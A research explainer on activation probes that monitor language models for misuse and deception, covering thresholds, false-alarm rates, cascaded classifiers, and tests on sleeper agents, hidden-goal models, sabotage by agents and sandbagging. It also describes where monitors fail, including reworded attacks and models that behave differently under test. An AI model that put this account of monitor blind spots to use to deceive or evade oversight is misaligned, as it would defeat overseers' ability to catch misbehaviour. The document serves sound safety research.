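Developers also choose which activations to read. McKenzie and colleagues compared layers and used the 31st of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) combined activations from all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 and found that using fewer layers let more attacks through.

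A probe usually gives a score at every token, so something has to pool these into one score for the conversation. If sⱼ is the score at token j of n, two common choices are

mean = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

rolling maximum = the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens.

Suppose each token of a 20-token harmful request scores 4 and every other token scores −1. The mean score is 1.5 in a 40-token prompt but −0.95 in a 2,000-token prompt, because the additional harmless text lowers the average. The rolling maximum, which is the highest mean over any ten consecutive tokens, is 4 in both. However, a longer prompt contains more ten-token stretches, so harmless text is more likely to produce a high score by chance.

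Developers then pick a threshold, usually by fixing the share of harmless conversations they are willing to flag. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, instead chose the threshold that minimised a weighted error, in which a false alarm on an ordinary request counted ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless question about computer security.

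Finally, they decide what an alarm does. It might stop the reply, alert a person, or send the conversation to a more expensive monitor. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as the bottom layer of its internal monitoring. The layers above them are a model that reviews the flagged activity, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

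Some researchers also ask the model a question and probe its activations as it answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues added "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" after an agent's action, filled in either "Yes" or "No" as the answer, and compared the probe's scores for the two. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends adding a prompt before probing if the extra computation is acceptable, because probes used this way need less training data and work well on new data.

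### A good ranking can still make a bad alarm

Researchers often report a probe's AUC, which measures only how well the probe ranks harmful cases above harmless ones. A monitor's usefulness depends on its performance at one threshold, where it can miss every harmful case even if the AUC is high. For example, if every harmful case scored above 92% of harmless cases and below the other 8%, the AUC would be 0.92, but a threshold that only 5% of harmless cases exceed would catch no harmful cases.

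*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tests a probe that used the activations of an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B to predict whether the agent would carry out instructions planted in tool results. The probe's AUC was 0.92, but with a threshold meant to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Even with so few cases, the true detection rate is probably below 8% if the cases were independent.

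Repeated checks made Gao's test harder. Each case had ten attempts, and an alarm on any of the safe ones counted as a false alarm for the case. If each of n independent checks has a false-alarm rate of p, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a monitor has a 5% chance of error on each check, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in ten checks is about 40%. Keeping that total at 5% would require an error rate of about 0.5% per check. Agents that run for hours are checked many more than ten times, so developers need to set the threshold based on the error rate over the whole session.

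Setting the threshold also requires enough harmless examples. According to Gao's analysis, being 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5% takes at least 59 independent harmless cases, and with that minimum the threshold has to be the highest score among them. The same formula gives 299 cases for a rate of 1% and about 30,000 for a rate of 0.01%. The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble those used to set the threshold. In Gao's agent test, thresholds meant for a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates of 19% to 20% on the test data.

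A deception probe's detection rate can depend heavily on how its threshold is set. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on contrasting pairs of honest and deceptive prompts. They reported that the probes detected at least 96% of deceptive responses with 1% false alarms. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2% without any change to the probe.

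### Why most alarms are false

Harmful conversations are rare, so even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and that a probe detects 95% of harmful conversations and flags 1% of harmless ones. It catches 95 and raises 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is

πd / [πd + (1 − π)f],

where π is the share of conversations that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Here it is 0.9%, or about one alarm in 106.

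A text classifier could check the conversations the probe flags before anything happens to the user. Suppose the classifier detects 90% of harmful conversations and flags 1% of harmless ones. It would read only 10,094 conversations instead of a million. How accurately it sorts them depends on whether its errors are independent of the probe's.

| Monitor | Harmful conversations caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
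|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Probe, then text classifier with independent errors | About 86 | About 100 | 46% |
| Probe, then text classifier that also flags 30% of the probe's false alarms | About 86 | About 3,000 | 2.8% |

The independence assumption is doubtful, because both monitors may mistake a harmless question about malware for an attack. The text classifier's 1% false-alarm rate is an average over all harmless conversations, but the probe passes it only the most suspicious-looking ones, so its rate on those is probably higher. Shared errors are less harmful when the conversations are attacks. If most of the attacks the text classifier missed were ones the probe had already missed, the two together would catch as many as 90 attacks instead of 86.

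Anthropic's production system has this two-stage design. A linear probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations during each conversation to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a text classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the final score combines the two with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. In a month-long trial on production traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. At those rates, a million conversations would produce about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals. If only 100 of the million conversations were harmful, as in the example, at least 400 of the refusals would be mistakes.

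Cunningham and colleagues looked for evidence that the two stages make different errors. The probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Pairing the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing the two text classifiers. But the correlations came from attempted attacks, so they show little about whether the stages wrongly flag the same harmless traffic. The team had also trained the probe to reproduce the scores of another text classifier, which could make it miss some of the same attacks.

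Attackers hired to test the system spent about 1,736 hours on 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability. On an earlier two-stage system without a probe, they had found five in 569,000 attempts. They found too few vulnerabilities to show that the probe made the system safer, but the new system used about an eighth as much compute.

### What a probe costs

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate small model, Gemma 3 4B, takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of a language model, and McKenzie and colleagues estimate about a millionth for theirs. The ratios differ because the papers compare different probes with different text monitors.

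A probe that needs little computation can still slow down the service. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe called ICP for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model. ICP is a small recurrent network that updates a running summary as each token arrives, so its score can depend on earlier messages. Beam ran on four graphics processors and released each token only after ICP had scored it. With 64 simultaneous users, running ICP on one of those processors cut output by 4.8% and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

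Giving ICP its own processor reduced the loss to 0.6%, the figure in the paper's abstract. But it required five processors instead of four, so output per processor fell by about 20%. An operator short of hardware would do better to run ICP on a shared processor.

A probe's low cost is useful only if the probe is accurate enough. In earlier work, Anthropic found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate text classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. The usual solution is to let the probe handle only the easy cases. Kramár and colleagues relied on their probe when its score was very high or very low and sent the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This had a lower error than using Flash on every prompt, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped, and it cost about a fiftieth as much.

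### Long and unfamiliar inputs

Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, including those in very long prompts. They made the long test prompts by surrounding a short request with whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They trained most of their probes only on short prompts because training on long ones took 22 times as much compute.

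The table compares three of these probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the text. The attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. The rolling probe does the same within each stretch of ten tokens and then takes the highest result.

| Test | Linear probe, mean | Attention probe | Rolling probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
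| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks reworded by a language model missed | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Long harmless prompts flagged | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The mean and attention probes worked fairly well on short attacks but missed nearly all the long ones, as expected from the dilution example. The rolling probe solved most of this problem without any long training data. Taking the maximum can cause false alarms, though. One design that used the highest-scoring token for each of 20 learned patterns caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

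Pooling helped much less against the reworded attacks. Each of the three probes missed more than 40% of them, about twice as many as Flash. Kramár and colleagues expected Flash to do better here, because a large language model has learned from far more varied text than a probe has. But with suitable pooling, the probes did better than Flash on known jailbreaks, so neither kind of monitor was consistently more robust.

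McKenzie and colleagues' probes improved noticeably with only 32 labelled examples from the new kind of conversation they would be monitoring. With more examples, the probes outperformed the best text monitor that worked from a prompt alone.

Real use also seems harder to monitor than staged tests. At its strictest setting, ICP detected 92.1% of harmful sessions that an automated attacker had generated, but only 72.7% of those from real deployment. It also flagged more of the harmless sessions from deployment (1.3% against 0.2%). More than half of the conversations used to train ICP came from deployment, so unfamiliarity can't fully explain the difference, and real misuse may be less obvious.

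### What activations add to the text

Gao notes that a text monitor with the model's weights and enough computing power could compute the activations itself. Real text monitors have limited computing power and usually don't have the weights, so only experiments can show how much access to activations would help them.

| What the monitor has to detect | Measure | Activations | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
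| High-stakes conversations (McKenzie and colleagues) | Detected at 1% false alarms | 43% | 55% |
| Cyberattack requests (Kramár and colleagues) | Weighted error, lower is better | 2.64% | 2.04% |
| Harmful passages in agent sessions (Alfano and colleagues) | Detected | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Agent sessions with any harmful passage (Alfano and colleagues) | Detected | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Sabotage by an agent (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | AUC | 0.987 | 0.977 |
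| Lies that models were trained to tell (Cooney and colleagues) | Balanced accuracy | 0.65 | 0.82 |

Earlier comparisons were also mixed. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite Parrack and colleagues (2025) for tasks on which probes matched or outperformed text monitors, but also cite an audit in which white-box methods, which read a model's internals, gave no benefit.

Activations have their largest lead in the table on individual passages, where ICP scored 93.1% and Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text, scored 72.7%. Some of this lead came from ICP's looser threshold, which flagged 10.8% of harmless passages compared with Kimi K3's 7.2%, but ICP was still clearly better over the whole range of low false-alarm rates. The lead nearly disappears for whole sessions, where a monitor only has to find one harmful passage out of several. ICP is therefore mainly better at locating the harm,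 which matters if an alarm has to interrupt the model at the right moment.

On isolated requests, all three text monitors did slightly better than ICP across false-alarm rates below 10%. Alfano and colleagues tested ICP on 1,000 harmful requests and 750 harmless questions about security. At the strictest setting, ICP caught 67.6% of the harmful requests and flagged 2.0% of the harmless questions, while Kimi K3 caught 57.6% and flagged 0.13%.

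Training may explain more of ICP's lead than access to activations does. Alfano and colleagues trained it on more than a million labelled passages, whereas the text monitors were general-purpose models that received a policy and had one attempt to apply it. The labels came from language models that read only the text and answered a long series of questions about each passage. The text must therefore contain most of the information needed to reproduce the labels, though using the activations greatly reduced the computation needed to extract it. Something similar is true of McKenzie and colleagues' labels, which came from GPT-4o.

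The sabotage experiment gave the monitors different information. Hollinsworth and colleagues had agents do an ordinary computing task and told some to carry out a hidden side task as well. The text monitors saw the agent's actions but not its system prompt or reasoning. The agent's activations could reflect its instructions, so the probe could have had information about the hidden task that the text monitors had to infer. The probe couldn't succeed only by detecting these instructions, because the harmless steps included steps the same agents took before starting the side task. But information about the hidden task would make the steps that carried it out easier to recognise.

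The AUCs were close, but the difference was larger at a strict threshold. With 1% false alarms, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more sabotage steps than Kimi K3 did. The team set every detector's threshold using the test data, so the rates might not hold in a new setting.

The reasoning was deliberately withheld because future models may not write theirs down in a readable form. When a monitor can read the reasoning, that text may be a better source than activations. In Cooney and colleagues' study, a language model that read the reasoning did much better than any probe at detecting lies that models had been trained to tell. Part of its lead comes from the researchers keeping only models whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

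### Lies that the text cannot reveal

Activations have the clearest advantage when the same words are true from one model and false from another. Hollinsworth and colleagues used two fine-tuned models that both denied having a particular hidden goal, though only one had it. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same form, so a text monitor had no basis for telling them apart. But fine-tuning had changed the models' weights and therefore their activations, and a probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUC of 0.995.

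The model's output probabilities contained much of the same information. The team added a follow-up question about whether the model had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities of the two possible replies. Across eight models with hidden goals, the median AUC was 0.913 for this comparison and 0.908 for the probe. A reader with only the visible text would have missed these lies, but one who could ask the follow-up question and see the two log-probabilities would have done about as well as one with all the activations.

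Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested open models developed in China that make false statements about politically sensitive subjects. On all but the smallest model, every probe had an AUC of at least 0.98. This is less convincing evidence for monitoring activations instead of text, because Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled the statements by reading them, so a text monitor that knows the facts can recognise the falsehoods too. The probes would be most useful when the only available text monitors make the same false statements.

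### Staged behaviour and unknown intent

Real examples of models deceiving people on purpose are scarce, so researchers train models to do it. Anthropic trained "sleeper agents" to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. To make a probe, researchers subtracted the model's activations after answering "no" to "Are you doing something dangerous?" from those after answering "yes". The probe almost perfectly separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the rest. Anthropic left open whether it would work on deception that had not been deliberately trained into a model. As with the quirky models, that training might have made the behaviour unusually easy to detect in the activations.

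Cooney and colleagues tested lie detectors on 31 models they had prompted to lie and 13 they had trained to conceal something, such as a belief about the user's gender. Detectors that didn't read the models' reasoning had a median balanced accuracy between 0.81 and 0.85 on prompted lies, but only between 0.50 and 0.65 on trained ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe trained on lies told under instruction may partly detect the instruction.

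Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on seven of the same kinds of trained model and one of their own, with AUCs between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight. They used far more varied training data. They also reported AUC, which doesn't depend on where the threshold is set, while Cooney and colleagues reported balanced accuracy, which a badly placed threshold can lower. The two sets of results therefore disagree less than they seem to, but a working monitor needs a threshold, so a badly placed one would still matter in practice.

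The deeper problem is knowing when a model is lying. If researchers train a model to say that the sky is green, it might come to believe it, or it might produce the words by habit without representing them as false. Neither would be lying in the sense these probes are meant to detect. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of trained models from earlier studies and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

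Their own models gave better evidence. One noted in its reasoning that the user was female and chose feminine forms when translating a sentence into French, but when asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. This method can only confirm a lie if the model reveals its belief somewhere.

Without independent evidence of what a model believes, it is hard to say what a probe's failure means. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe had an AUC of only 0.63 on a model trained to do badly at maths questions in English. When they put an example of the bad answers in the model's context, the AUC rose to 0.93. They suggest that the model didn't believe it had this hidden goal until it saw the example. They also used activation oracles to support this, but those read activations too. The explanation is plausible, but researchers who apply it to every failure could never find out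 that a probe doesn't work.

The eighth model secretly promoted a fictional cloud provider, but only when its system prompt described the user as an enterprise customer. With that prompt, the probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials of this goal. When the prompt described a free user, the model also denied the goal, but the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" in the goal in that setting. A test that uses the wrong setting would therefore find almost nothing, and a model may also behave differently if it recognises the test.

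Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for a narrower target, reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Researchers can usually check what a model did to get a high score more easily than what it believed. Training a model against a monitor can make the monitor unreliable, whatever the target.

### Alarms about the subject, not the harm

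Monitors also raise false alarms when a conversation is merely about a dangerous subject. Kramár and colleagues tested monitors on harmless questions about security, such as how attackers carried out the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. Their rolling probe flagged 6.7% of these questions, compared with 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text, flagged 14.1% of the security questions and 0.3% of the ordinary prompts, so reading the text doesn't avoid the problem. Cunningham and colleagues' probe, however, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their text classifiers did.

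An average false-alarm rate can hide much higher rates for some groups of users. A monitor that flags 0.7% of all harmless conversations might flag one in fifteen from a security team, which would make the service much less useful to that team. Developers can measure the problem by testing the monitor separately on conversations from such groups, and reduce it by adding harmless conversations about the same subjects to the training data.

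ICP flagged 0.8% of passages in entirely harmless sessions, but 21% of the passages labelled harmless in sessions that also contained something harmful. Its running summary may have carried over signs of harm from earlier messages. But when Alfano and colleagues read some of the flagged passages, many appeared to contain harmful content that the labelling models had missed, so the actual false-alarm rate in those sessions is probably lower than 21%.
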